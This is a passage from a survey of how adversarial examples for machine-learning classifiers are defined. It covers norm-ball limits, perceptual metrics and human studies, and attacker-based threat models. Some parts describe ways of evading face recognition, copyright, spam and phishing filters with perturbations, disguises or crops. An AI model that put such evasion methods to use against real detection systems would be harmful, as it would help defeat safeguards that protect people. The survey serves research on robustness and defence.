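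They chose the name because it fits a task in which the model receives a corrupted copy of an input and has to recover the original's label. For example, a machine that reads a smudged postcode should report the digit the sender wrote, even if the smudge makes it look like another digit. c(x) is the correct standard for such a task, but most work on adversarial examples uses it as a substitute for c(x'), which nobody has collected.

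The standard objective for adversarial training follows from this definition in three steps. Here y is c(x), δ is the perturbation and S is the set of allowed perturbations.

1. Give each input a score of 1 if some δ in S makes h(x + δ) differ from y, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the corrupted-instance risk.
2. This score is useless for training by gradients, because a small change to the model's parameters, θ, usually leaves it at exactly 0 or 1. Replace it with the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause, max L(θ, x + δ, y).
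3. Choose the parameters that make the average as small as possible.

The result is the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over labelled inputs. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training.

The objective can be computed because the label y is fixed before the attacker chooses δ. The error-region definition would require c(x + δ), a new label for every image the attack generates. The prediction-change definition would replace y with the model's own answer, so a model that always gave the same answer would score perfectly. Prediction change can be used to test a finished model, but training one requires labels.

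Mądry and colleagues also read the objective as a guarantee that no allowed attack succeeds if the loss is small for every perturbation in S. With the usual loss, −log of the probability given to y, a value below 0.69 means that y has more than half of the probability, so the model answers y. But an attack may miss the largest loss in S, so a low loss in an experiment does not prove that every allowed attack fails. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks were 89% accurate on MNIST and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10.

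Mu and Lim use a slightly narrower definition, in which x' is adversarial only if h(x) = y and h(x') ≠ y. They ask whether an original that the model misclassifies should count as an adversarial example for a neighbour that the model classifies correctly, but they leave the question open and keep the definition.

### The norm ball as a way of copying labels

Goodfellow's view that the norm ball is a cheap way to label attack images, and the research built on it "a toy game", has a practical consequence for the choice of distance. A good distance keeps harmless changes close and changes of class far away. He compared some MNIST digits, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s:

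| Pair of images | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|
| The closest two different digits by ℓ2, a 4 and a 9 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| The closest two different digits by ℓ∞, a 4 and a 9 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| A 4 and the same 4 under random noise | 4.8 | 0.3 |

The noisy 4 is further from the clean 4 in ℓ2 distance than some 9s are from some 4s. An ℓ2 ball large enough to include the noisy 4 could therefore also include a different digit, for which the copied label would be wrong. The ℓ∞ distance between the noisy 4 and the clean 4 is much smaller than the distance between any two digits of different classes. Goodfellow explains that an ℓ∞ limit stops an attacker from erasing or drawing a stroke by concentrating the whole change on a few pixels. His comparison covers only digits already in the dataset, but an attacker can draw new ones.

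Noise of 0.3 is easy to see, but that doesn't matter to him as long as the label stays the same. He expects other fields to need other rules for copying labels. For malware, the natural rule would be to copy the label whenever a change to the code preserves what it does.

### Three objections to distance limits

The first of Evans's three objections to distance limits was that every model with boundaries has adversarial examples, which he said the usual two-dimensional drawings obscure. In a drawing, only a few inputs lie near a boundary, and each is close to at most three classes. He argued that with thousands of dimensions, every input lies near boundaries and is close to every class.

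Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, prove a version of this for "concentrated" spaces, such as random bit strings, in which almost every point lies close to any set that isn't tiny. If a classifier's labels can be split into two groups that each cover a reasonable share of the inputs, almost every input lies close to one whose label is in the other group. So small changes can alter the prediction almost everywhere, unless the classifier gives nearly all inputs the same label.

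If any small change to the input that changes the model's answer counts as an adversarial example, even a perfect classifier has them. Take strings of 10,000 bits, all equally likely, and let the true label be "yes" if more than half of the bits are 1. A program that counts the 1s is never wrong. But in about 99% of strings the number of 1s is within 130 of 5,000, so an attacker who can flip about 130 bits can change the program's answer on about 99% of strings. The new answers are all correct, because the flips change the true label too.

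The objection shows that the mere existence of such examples is not a defect. It has less force against measuring how many real inputs lie within a stated ε of a boundary, because that number varies between models. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether natural images form a concentrated space, and the smoothed ImageNet classifier has no boundary within 0.5 of at least 49% of its test images. A model can also avoid the problem by abstaining. Cullen and colleagues describe a global form of robustness in which any two inputs within ε of each other get the same answer unless the model abstains on one of them. Such a model gives no answer in a strip between the classes, though an attacker may still be able to push an input into that strip.

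Goodfellow shares Evans's second objection, that distance limits restrict attackers unnaturally, and titled one of his slides "Real Attacks Will not be in the Norm Ball". Even switching from one norm to another can defeat a defence. He reports that the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which is highly robust to ℓ∞ changes, fails when the limit is on the ℓ1 distance (the sum of all the pixel changes). A certificate for one norm can also guarantee little under another. By Cullen and colleagues' formula for converting between norms, an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 on an image with 150,528 pixel values covers every ℓ∞ change only up to about 0.0013, a third of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

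Evans's third objection was that the definition treats all adversarial examples as equally valuable, which they aren't to an attacker. As Goodfellow notes, someone who wants to get past face recognition into a secure building has to be mistaken for a person with access, not just for anyone else. Some examples also take more work to find than others. In Evans's white-box experiments on CIFAR-10, one attack needed 82 iterations on average, but only 3.6 for the 20 easiest images. An attacker who needs just a few successes would start with those images, and an average over the test set doesn't show how little work they take.

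The best reply to all three is that the game's rules, though artificial, are clear, and anyone can replay it. Defences often look strong when their developers test them but fail against an attacker who has studied them. Goodfellow describes one common cause, gradient masking, in which the defence denies the attacker a useful gradient without making the decision boundary safer. A stated norm ball makes such failures easy to demonstrate, because a single adversarial x' inside it refutes a claim that it contains none. Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited attacks on their networks, and Goodfellow reports that the MNIST network was still regarded as highly robust within its norm ball after months of public scrutiny.

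The reply holds only for defences that lose the game. If ε is small enough to preserve the label, losing reveals a real weakness, because an attacker with more freedom can do everything a restricted one can. Winning is much weaker evidence of robustness. Goodfellow had hoped that some simple method would do well both inside the ball and on inputs where performance is harder to measure. Instead, the best results came from optimising the measured score directly, and the defences didn't generalise beyond the ball.

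### Random changes instead of the worst one

Some recent work still compares the model's predictions before and after a perturbation, but measures how often they agree instead of looking for the worst case. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide to this approach, defines x' as adversarial if the model labels it differently from x. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a random perturbation leaves the label unchanged. If 997 out of 1,000 random perturbations do so, the estimate is 99.7%. The guide recommends the measure for large models in benign settings, where nobody is looking for the worst input. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for probabilistic robustness, notes that many applications only need the risk to stay below an acceptable threshold. *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, a 2022 paper that forms a chapter of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep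 Learning* (2025), applies the idea to training models to resist most perturbations rather than all of them.

Random perturbations reveal little about what an attacker can find. In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, a network with two hidden layers made no errors under Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel, but it was wrong every time under smaller perturbations, averaging 0.058, that they had searched for.

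Recent papers differ on whether to compare a model's prediction on an altered input with the true label or with its original prediction. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) defines an adversarial example by the true label but describes robustness as an unchanged prediction. If a model misreads a scan and misreads every slightly altered version in the same way, every altered version is an adversarial example under that definition, yet the model counts as perfectly robust on that scan. Mu and Lim's formula for probabilistic robustness uses the true label, so the model fails by their measure.

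### What these definitions miss and what they wrongly count

Both definitions need an original input, so neither covers Goodfellow's apple or the digits that Song and colleagues generated from scratch.

The prediction-change definition also misses any error that the model makes on both the original input and the altered one. If an attacker slightly alters one of the 882 malicious PDFs that Hidost already missed, and Hidost still classifies it as benign, this is not a failure under the prediction-change definition. It is a failure under the corrupted-instance definition, because the original PDF's label is "malicious".

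If someone redraws a 3 as a 7 and the model still answers "3", this is robust behaviour under both definitions. A certificate guaranteeing the answer "3" throughout a ball that includes the redrawn digit would prove that the model misclassifies that digit.

If the model correctly answers "7" instead, both count this as a successful attack. The min-max objective trains this mistake into the model, because the loss still uses the old label and so penalises the correct new answer. A larger ε tests more inputs but makes such cases more likely.

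## Definitions based on what people can perceive

People can help decide whether an altered image is an adversarial example either as labellers, who say what the image shows, or as detectors, who say whether someone has altered it. If someone pastes a bright sticker into the corner of a cat photograph, labellers will still say "cat", but detectors will notice the sticker.

Perception-based definitions depend on whether people can tell an altered image from the original, and sometimes also on how people label it. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, give a definition that uses only the first of these human judgements. They write d*(x, x') for how different the original image x and the altered image x' look to people, and ε* for the threshold up to which people can't tell them apart, which may vary from image to image. The altered image is adversarial if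 d*(x, x') ≤ ε* and the model misclassifies it.

Such a limit rules out the 3 that someone redraws as a 7. People who can't tell x' from x have no basis for labelling them differently, so where people's labels are the standard, it is safe to copy the label of x. People can also give x' and x the same label when they do see a difference, as the sticker shows, but some papers treat the two roles as one. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), on medical scans, describes a requirement that observers can't perceive the perturbation, but expresses it through the classification and location that people perceive. A visible change could leave both intact. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* describes pairs of images that look identical to the human eye, but its mathematics uses a small norm, which doesn't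 involve people.

### Why it matters that nobody notices

Szegedy and colleagues reported that for every network they studied, and for every sample, they could make an adversarial version that was "visually hard to distinguish" from the original. An error on a hard image, such as a cat in thick fog, would not have been surprising, because a person might make it too. But if two images look the same to people and the network gets only one of them right, nothing people can see explains the error, so the network must be relying on something people don't use.

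There is also a security argument, which Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) illustrate with an airport example in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. If staff realise that a passenger is wearing a disguise to fool a face-recognition system, they can detain the passenger, so the system's mistake does little harm. If they don't notice the alteration, they have no reason to step in.

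Both arguments depend on knowing what people notice, and d* has no formula. Researchers have replaced it with pixel distances, distances computed by neural networks, and tests on people.

### Pixel distances as a stand-in for the eye

Most attacks use an ℓp norm as a proxy for human perception, as *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) observes. For the proxy to work, closeness in the norm would have to be both necessary and sufficient for two images to look alike, and Sharif and colleagues argue that it is neither.

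Small rotations and shifts violate the first condition. In two examples that fooled a classifier of 32 × 32 colour images, the altered picture still looked much like the original. But at least 3,010 of its 3,072 pixel values had changed, and at least one had changed by 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any norm ball large enough to include these pictures would also include many that look nothing like the original.

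To test the second condition, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with 399 people in total. Each participant saw 25 images and chose the best of ten labels for each. One group saw unaltered images, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw images that the researchers had altered to mislead people as well as the network, with changes of about the same size. For the digits, a member of the team made these alterations by hand in a photo editor. For the photographs, they steered the attack towards images that scored badly on SSIM, an older formula for perceived similarity. The table shows how often participants chose the correct label:

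| Limit on the change | Images | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, under 5% of pixels on average | MNIST digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2 distance of 6 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

So a small norm doesn't guarantee that two images look alike, or even that people give them the same label. The result depends on the limits, which were generous. A limit of 0.1 is about three times the 8/255 that Laidlaw and colleagues allow on the same dataset. Sharif and colleagues accept that tighter limits might make it impossible to fool people, but point out that they could also stop attacks from fooling the network.

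The participants in these studies labelled images. If two groups disagree about what a pair of images shows, the images must look different, which is enough to support the conclusion about norms. But agreement doesn't show that the images look the same. The 97% in the first row means that people could still read the attacked digits, though they may well have noticed the stray pixels. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that some threats call for testing whether people can spot the alteration.

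Other simple formulas don't do much better. Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of two actors in a photograph, and the result had a higher SSIM similarity to the original (0.95, where 1 means identical) than a copy with random noise added (0.87). *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures with people's judgements of when a difference becomes just noticeable, and none matched. The closest was the ℓ3 norm, which cubes each pixel's change, adds up the results and takes the cube root, but its value when people first noticed a difference still varied a good deal.

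### Distances computed by neural networks

Researchers also measure how similar two images are by comparing what happens inside an image network when it processes each one. Sharif and colleagues recall that Goodfellow and colleagues found adversarial examples "particularly disappointing" because computer vision already relied on this measure, and the examples included pairs of images that looked the same to people but that the network processed differently.

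The distances still turned out to be useful for ordinary distortions. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced the best-known one, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). It compares two images in four steps:

1. Run both images through a trained network and record its internal activations at several layers. Each position in a layer has a list of activations, one for each pattern that the layer responds to.
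2. Scale every list to length 1, so that only the mix of patterns counts and not their overall strength.
3. At each position, subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each difference by a weight, square the results and add them up.
4. Average over the positions in each layer, then add up the layers.

For example, suppose a position has the activations (3, 4) in one image and (6, 8) in the other. Both lists scale to (0.6, 0.8), so this position adds nothing to the distance. If the second list were (4, 3), it would scale to (0.8, 0.6), and with weights of 1 the position would add 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

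To check such measures, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 judgements in which a person looked at a small image patch and chose which of two distorted versions was closer to it. People agreed with each other 73.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Distances computed with three standard networks matched people's choices 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for ℓ2 and 63.1% for SSIM. The networks therefore closed 36% to 53% of the gap between ℓ2 and human agreement.

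Those distortions included blur, noise and compression. Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS on adversarial perturbations. They showed people a photograph for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the altered version for one second (or the two images in reverse order), and asked whether the images were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. The share of "different" answers, which was their measure of how perceptible an attack was, had a correlation of 0.94 with the average LPIPS distance. This correlation is high, but it is between averages for whole groups of images, so it doesn't show that LPIPS can predict whether people will notice one particular change.

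Laidlaw and colleagues then used LPIPS in place of d* to define a "neural perceptual" adversarial example, and trained networks against attacks that fit this definition. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, one such network withstood all five of the other attack types, none of which it had been trained on, for 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for a network trained on ℓ2 attacks.

LPIPS is computed by a neural network, so it has adversarial examples of its own. *E-LPIPS* (2019) reports pairs of images that look different to people but are close under LPIPS, and pairs that look nearly the same but are far apart under LPIPS. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) describes imperceptible changes that reverse a metric's ranking of which of two images is more like a third, without changing people's judgement. An attacker can therefore look for visible changes that stay within an LPIPS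 limit, and a definition based on LPIPS would wrongly count these as imperceptible.

### Asking people directly

The remaining option is to show people the images, though the result depends on what they are asked. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which attacks AI models that answer questions about pictures, includes two such tests. In one, people saw 25 altered and 25 unaltered images and labelled each "perturbed" or "clean". They flagged 42% of the altered images when the changes were up to 16 steps on the 255-step pixel scale, and 27.4% when the changes were up to 8 steps. These detection rates mean little without the false-alarm rates, and people mislabelled more of the unaltered images at the lower setting.

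In the other test, people saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack but only about 30% of those from the paper's own attack. The researchers had told them that exactly half were perturbed, when all of them were. Since everyone had to pick half, the four percentages must average 50% however obvious the changes are. The test can rank the attacks by how perturbed their images look, but it can't show that any of them is imperceptible.

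SCOOTER, the evaluation framework by Fazlija and colleagues, deals with these problems more carefully, starting with the definition. The original x must have exactly one correct label, and the model must get it right. The attacker then transforms x into x' by some method that no ℓp limit on the pixels describes, such as recolouring. x' is an "unrestricted adversarial example" if it meets three conditions:

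1. The label that people most often give to x' is the one they most often give to x.
2. The model's answer on x' differs from that label.
3. When people rate how modified images look, the average for altered images is within a tolerance Δ of the average for originals.

People label images in the first two conditions and try to detect alterations in the third. The third condition is met if altered images look no more doctored than unaltered images from the same source, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold depends on whether people can tell x' from its own original. A picture of a cat whose collar has been changed from red to blue could meet the third condition, although anyone who saw both pictures would notice the difference.

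To measure this, each participant rated 50 unaltered ImageNet photographs and 50 images from a single attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Participants did not necessarily see both the original and the attacked version of any photograph. Six more images were attention checks.

Most experiments look for a difference between two groups, but here an attack succeeds if there is none. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there isn't one. If it were treated as proof, almost any attack would pass a study with very few participants. Fazlija and colleagues therefore pass an attack's images only if the data show, with statistical significance, that the two average ratings lie within 0.2 points of each other. They based this tolerance on how much the ratings of unaltered photographs varied between groups of participants.

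They tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, a kind of image generator. The success rate in the table is the share of images for which the attack fooled the target, a ResNet-50 network hardened with adversarial training.

| Attack | Method | Participants | Success against the model | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, unaltered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
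| SemanticAdv | Colour | 74 | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Colour | 61 | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 61 | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 50 | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 50 | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 50 | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

None of the six attacks passed. Even AdvPP, the least noticeable, had a gap more than five times the tolerance, and it rarely fooled the model. Earlier work had described attacks of this kind as imperceptible, sometimes based on automated image-quality scores. Those scores ranked the six attacks in almost the opposite order to people, with Natural Color Fool first. Fazlija and colleagues also checked 15 formulas that compare an altered image with its original. Even the best rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with people's ratings.

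The test conditions may explain some of the failure. A hardened network probably forces attackers to make larger changes, and the participants had just read about common ways of modifying images and practised spotting them. People who aren't looking for alterations would presumably miss more. But a gap of one to nearly three points on a four-point range is too large for vigilance alone to explain.

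The six attacks produced 6,924 images that fooled the model, but none of them qualifies as an unrestricted adversarial example under this definition, because the third condition concerns averages. Even an AdvPP image that every participant took for a real photograph would not qualify.

### Everything a network accepts as a cat

All of these definitions concern images near an original image. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) instead compare all the images that a network accepts as a cat with all those that people would accept. They define the network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of all possible images that it labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence.

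To sample this set, they start from an image of pure random noise and adjust its pixels, step by step, to raise the network's confidence in "cat" until it passes 90%. They repeat this from many random starts and measure the dimension of the resulting collection, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its images vary. Their main measure is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the collection's principal directions, the ratio is

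(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in any others, this comes to k.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The set of images that a standard network assigns to each class has a dimension of about 3,060, whereas the real photographs in a class have a dimension of about 10, or about 20 by a second measure. For CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the set of images that match a caption has a dimension of about 135,000 out of 150,528, and the dimension is just as high for a gibberish caption as for "a photo of a bedroom". Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, the network classifies exponentially more images as cats than people would, and nearly all of these images look like noise to people. This mismatch is called "exponential misalignment".

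Salvatore and colleagues use this to explain why small perturbations work. If the "cat" set extends in almost every direction, then every image, including a photograph of a dog, lies close to it. In a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises to the maximum. (Two random images are 512 apart on this scale.) If this explanation is right, robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets, and across 18 networks they did. The sets in the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions. In one of these networks, the classes with the fewest dimensions, 80 to 140, produced a few samples that people could recognise as a deer, a dog and a horse.

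The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The figure of 10 describes the photographs in a dataset, but people also recognise cats in sketches, cartoons and grainy pictures, so the human set is larger. The network's samples also start as random noise, which already varies in nearly all 3,072 directions. If a tiny change is enough to make a fragile network classify noise as a cat with high confidence, the samples will still be almost pure noise, and their dimension will be high for that reason. The dimension is therefore partly another measure of the network's fragility, and its correlation with robustness is weaker evidence of a cause than it appears. The mismatch doesn't depend on how dimension is measured, since the networks do give confident labels to images that people see as noise.

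These noise images have no original to compare them with, so definitions based on whether people notice a change don't cover them. The error-region definition doesn't cover them either, because of Tramèr and colleagues' rule for inputs without a true label.

### When people fail and the model does not

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual definition. The change must be larger than some limit, D(x, x') > ε, and the model must still give the correct answer, f(x') = y. The attack lowers the model's loss for the original label and pushes the image back to distance ε whenever it comes too close to the original. On CIFAR-10, the pictures become coloured noise while the network's confidence in the original label stays near 100%.

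Borji ran a pilot, with five people and 260 judgements, to test how well people recognise the images. The participants recognised 85% of the unaltered images but only 8% at the largest perturbation, where they chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The model was right every time. With so few people the figures are rough (the 95% interval for the 8% runs from 0 to 25%), but the drop is far too large to be chance. Random noise of the same size reduced people's accuracy to 5%, so on this evidence the attack is no worse for people than ordinary noise. The attack is unusual because it doesn't affect the model.

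None of the three formulas that compare labels clearly counts these images as adversarial. The model's answer hasn't changed, and it matches the original's label. Whether that answer is an error depends on the true label of an unrecognisable picture. The model has done better than people if the task is to recover the original, as with the smudged postcode, but it should have abstained if the task is to report what the picture shows. Borji is worried because systems often use a model's confidence to catch inputs it can't handle, and a confidence check flagged none of these images. The attack also succeeded every time against an adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy.

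Borji's formula doesn't mention people, although the idea behind it is about what people can recognise. A large change satisfies the formula even if the picture is still easy to recognise. This seems to have happened with MNIST, where a second network, used as a stand-in for people, still classified 94% of the altered digits correctly. To match the idea, the definition would need a third condition requiring that people can no longer label the image.

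### What falls outside, and whether it matters

Perception-based definitions require that people don't notice the change, so they exclude some of the best-known attacks. An adversarial patch is a conspicuous printed pattern that an attacker places in a scene. Laidlaw and colleagues note that a patch may visibly alter an image without changing its true class. Such patches fall outside their definition, as do stickers on a stop sign if drivers can see them.

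Unusual but unaltered photographs are also excluded, though for a different reason. Nobody altered Goodfellow's picture of an apple in a mesh bag, so there is no change to notice. Sharif and colleagues and Fazlija and colleagues both require the model to classify the original correctly, so an unaltered photograph that the model misclassifies can't qualify. Laidlaw and colleagues' formula has no such requirement, so, read literally, it counts any misclassified photograph as an adversarial example at distance zero from itself.

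One objection to these definitions is that a visible attack can do just as much harm as an imperceptible one. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. Pirates crop the picture or film a television screen. Viewers can see this but don't mind, because they want the attack to succeed. In another example, someone posts compromising pictures of a victim and has to evade an automated filter. The people who see the pictures are neither helping the attacker nor guarding against the attack, and it makes no difference whether they notice the alteration.

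Gilmer and colleagues also question comparing an adversarial example with an original. A guard who checks faces at a door never sees a disguised visitor without the disguise, so the visitor has to avoid looking suspicious but doesn't have to resemble any earlier image.

Sharif and colleagues would answer that perceptual similarity is one of several subjects to study. They set aside attacks that don't aim for it, such as patterns that are meaningless to people but that a model classifies as street signs, though they agree that defending against such attacks is important. Focusing on perceptual similarity is a reasonable way to identify what was puzzling about the panda example, even if no criminal ever uses an imperceptible perturbation.

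Imperceptibility matters for security only if a person is watching, would recognise the change as an attack, and can act in time. The airport guard meets all three conditions. A driver who sees stickers on a stop sign may take them for graffiti, and nobody may be watching the input to a copyright filter. Gilmer and colleagues ask anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons to describe at least one realistic situation in which an attacker would have to follow those rules.

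## Definitions based on what an attacker wants and can do

OpenAI's 2017 blog post defines adversarial examples as inputs "that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Whether a picture meets this definition depends on who gave it to the model and why, so nobody can tell from the pixels alone. Gilmer and colleagues, who adopt this definition, write that what matters is "that an adversary supplied it, not that the example itself is somehow special".

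Under these definitions, the same photograph can be harmless in one person's album and adversarial when someone else uploads it to get past a filter. The attacker needn't be a criminal. Goodfellow took the role himself when he photographed an apple in a mesh bag to fool an image-tagging model, which labelled the picture only as "material". The model labelled a blurred version "still life photography", which showed that it could handle that kind of image, and he concluded that the bag had distracted it. His family weren't sure that the object was an apple, but they could tell it was fruit. If he had taken the same picture without meaning to fool a model, the wrong label would have been an ordinary error.

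### Why intent matters and success does not

The best argument for including intent is that attackers choose their inputs. Developers usually estimate how often a model fails by testing it on random inputs. An attacker can search for one input that causes a mistake and, as Goodfellow points out, send it every time they use the system, so a failure that would occur once in a million random inputs occurs on every attempt. Gilmer and colleagues cite their earlier result on a synthetic dataset, where an adversary could reliably find errors in a model that was wrong on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs.

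Goodfellow doesn't require an adversarial example to fool the model, because error rates on adversarial examples then couldn't be used to tell a strong model from a weak one. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 test images and the model still gets 890 of them right. Its error rate on adversarial examples is 11%. If only the images that fooled the model counted, the error rate would be 110 out of 110, or 100%, as it would be for every model that an attack fooled even once.

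Fenaux and Kerschbaum require success, but they could report the same experiment as 110 successes in 1,000 attempts. The disagreement is mostly about what to call the 890 failures. A drawback of counting failures is that the error rate then depends on the attacker's skill, so it means little without a description of the attack. An incompetent attacker could make 1,000 useless changes, all intended to fool the model, and the error rate would be close to zero.

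The 2017 definition still needs a standard for what counts as a mistake. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) use correctness, as Goodfellow does. Their example is whether a number is prime, which arithmetic determines and people may well get wrong. Under this standard, the attacker aims for h(x') ≠ c(x'), the error-region condition.

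This allowed Elsayed and colleagues to test whether the attacks can fool people too. They added a layer to each of ten image networks to imitate how the eye blurs whatever lies away from the centre of gaze, then altered photographs to fool all ten networks at once. They showed the altered photographs to 38 people, each image for about 63 milliseconds, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, they added the same perturbations upside down, to check that any effect didn't come from poorer image quality alone. The attacks influenced people's choices. The right label for a photograph can't be calculated, as it can for a prime number, so in practice they measured mistakes with the corrupted-instance formula, which uses the label of the unaltered photograph, and assumed that their changes were too small to make that label wrong.

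### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues treat an attack as a game whose rules researchers should state. The rules cover whether the attacker wants any error or a particular one, how much they know about the model, what they can submit, and who moves first. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect samples of the attack and train on them, but an attacker who moves second can design the attack around the defence.

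For what the attacker can submit, they distinguish five classes:

| Class | What the attacker can submit | A concrete case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that nobody can detect | None that Gilmer and colleagues found compelling |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirate streams a boxing match and crops the picture to evade copyright software |
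| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks or sounds genuine to people | Someone banned from a building wears a disguise to get past both the cameras and the guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | A spammer designs an advertisement as an image to evade a filter |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

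Attackers in the first two classes receive a random input and have to alter it, while the others can choose or build their own. A spammer who needs to deliver one particular message has less freedom than one who only needs to get some advertisement through. Malware authors are also content-constrained attackers, because their files have to keep working.

An attacker's class depends on the surroundings as well as the goal. If no guards watch the cameras, the banned visitor doesn't need to look genuine and becomes an unconstrained attacker. Gilmer and colleagues also consider a television advertisement that secretly orders a voice assistant to buy something. The sound has to seem innocent only if somebody is listening and the device doesn't confirm the order aloud. If the device does confirm it, listeners will hear about the order anyway, so the attacker has little reason to disguise the sound.

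Fenaux and Kerschbaum try to put all five classes into one formula. They represent whatever is watching for attacks as a function D, which returns 1 for inputs it considers adversarial and 0 for the rest. Adversarial inputs are indistinguishable from benign ones if

|Pr[D(x) = 1 for adversarial x] − Pr[D(x) = 1 for benign x]| = 0.

They accept that exact equality is unrealistic and propose a looser version. The formula describes what an attacker has to avoid but leaves out part of what some attackers need to achieve. For example, a blank email would raise no suspicion, but it would be useless to a spammer.

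### Few attackers need to be invisible

Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences that used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random test input and can change it by at most ε in some norm. Many of these papers cited security as their motivation. Gilmer and colleagues examined the scenarios that such papers mentioned and asked whether a real attacker would choose this method over a simpler one.

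"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" usually finds a simpler attack than making small changes to the input. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Wind also knocks signs down, so cars have to cope with missing signs. A driver who wants to avoid camera fines could make a number plate that the software misreads, but people may review the photograph. A spray that overexposes the plate in the photograph would defeat both the software and the reviewer. A visitor who has to impersonate an authorised person would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which also fools the guard, to printed glasses that fool only the software.

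Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system where an attacker would have to make indistinguishable changes, and found no compelling case. They accept that subtlety can help, because a less noticeable attack is easier to deny and may work for longer. But an attacker who benefits from subtlety can still use a more visible change or a different starting input, and a defence built on the norm-ball rules does not cover either option.

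Real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe in NIST's taxonomy fit this argument. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition, by people who wore masks, used deepfakes or presented images or videos of someone else. US prosecutors say a man in New Jersey used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Researchers also examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of the optimisation that attacks in research papers rely on.

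These cases show that crude attacks are common, but they can't show that subtle ones are rare. ID.me could count only the attempts it noticed. The phishing study covered only pages that the detector was unsure about, so its sample would have excluded any attack that made the detector confidently wrong.

Gilmer and colleagues also point out that the usual rules don't account for what they call the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model will get the input wrong. If a model misclassifies 5% of random inputs, the attacker needs about twenty tries on average. Every defence they surveyed was open to the attack, and some made it easier by raising the model's error rate on unaltered inputs. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that reports whether a picture contains a hot dog, did something similar when they fooled it with objects such as a granola bar and a traffic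 cone, presumably without any expertise in machine learning.

Gilmer and colleagues attacked the ℓ∞-robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues under looser rules. They allowed any change to the background, meaning pixels more than two steps from the ink of the digit, so the original digit remained clearly legible. The network's accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. This required no access to the network's weights or training data, and the median number of attempts before an error was six.

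### The case for studying small changes

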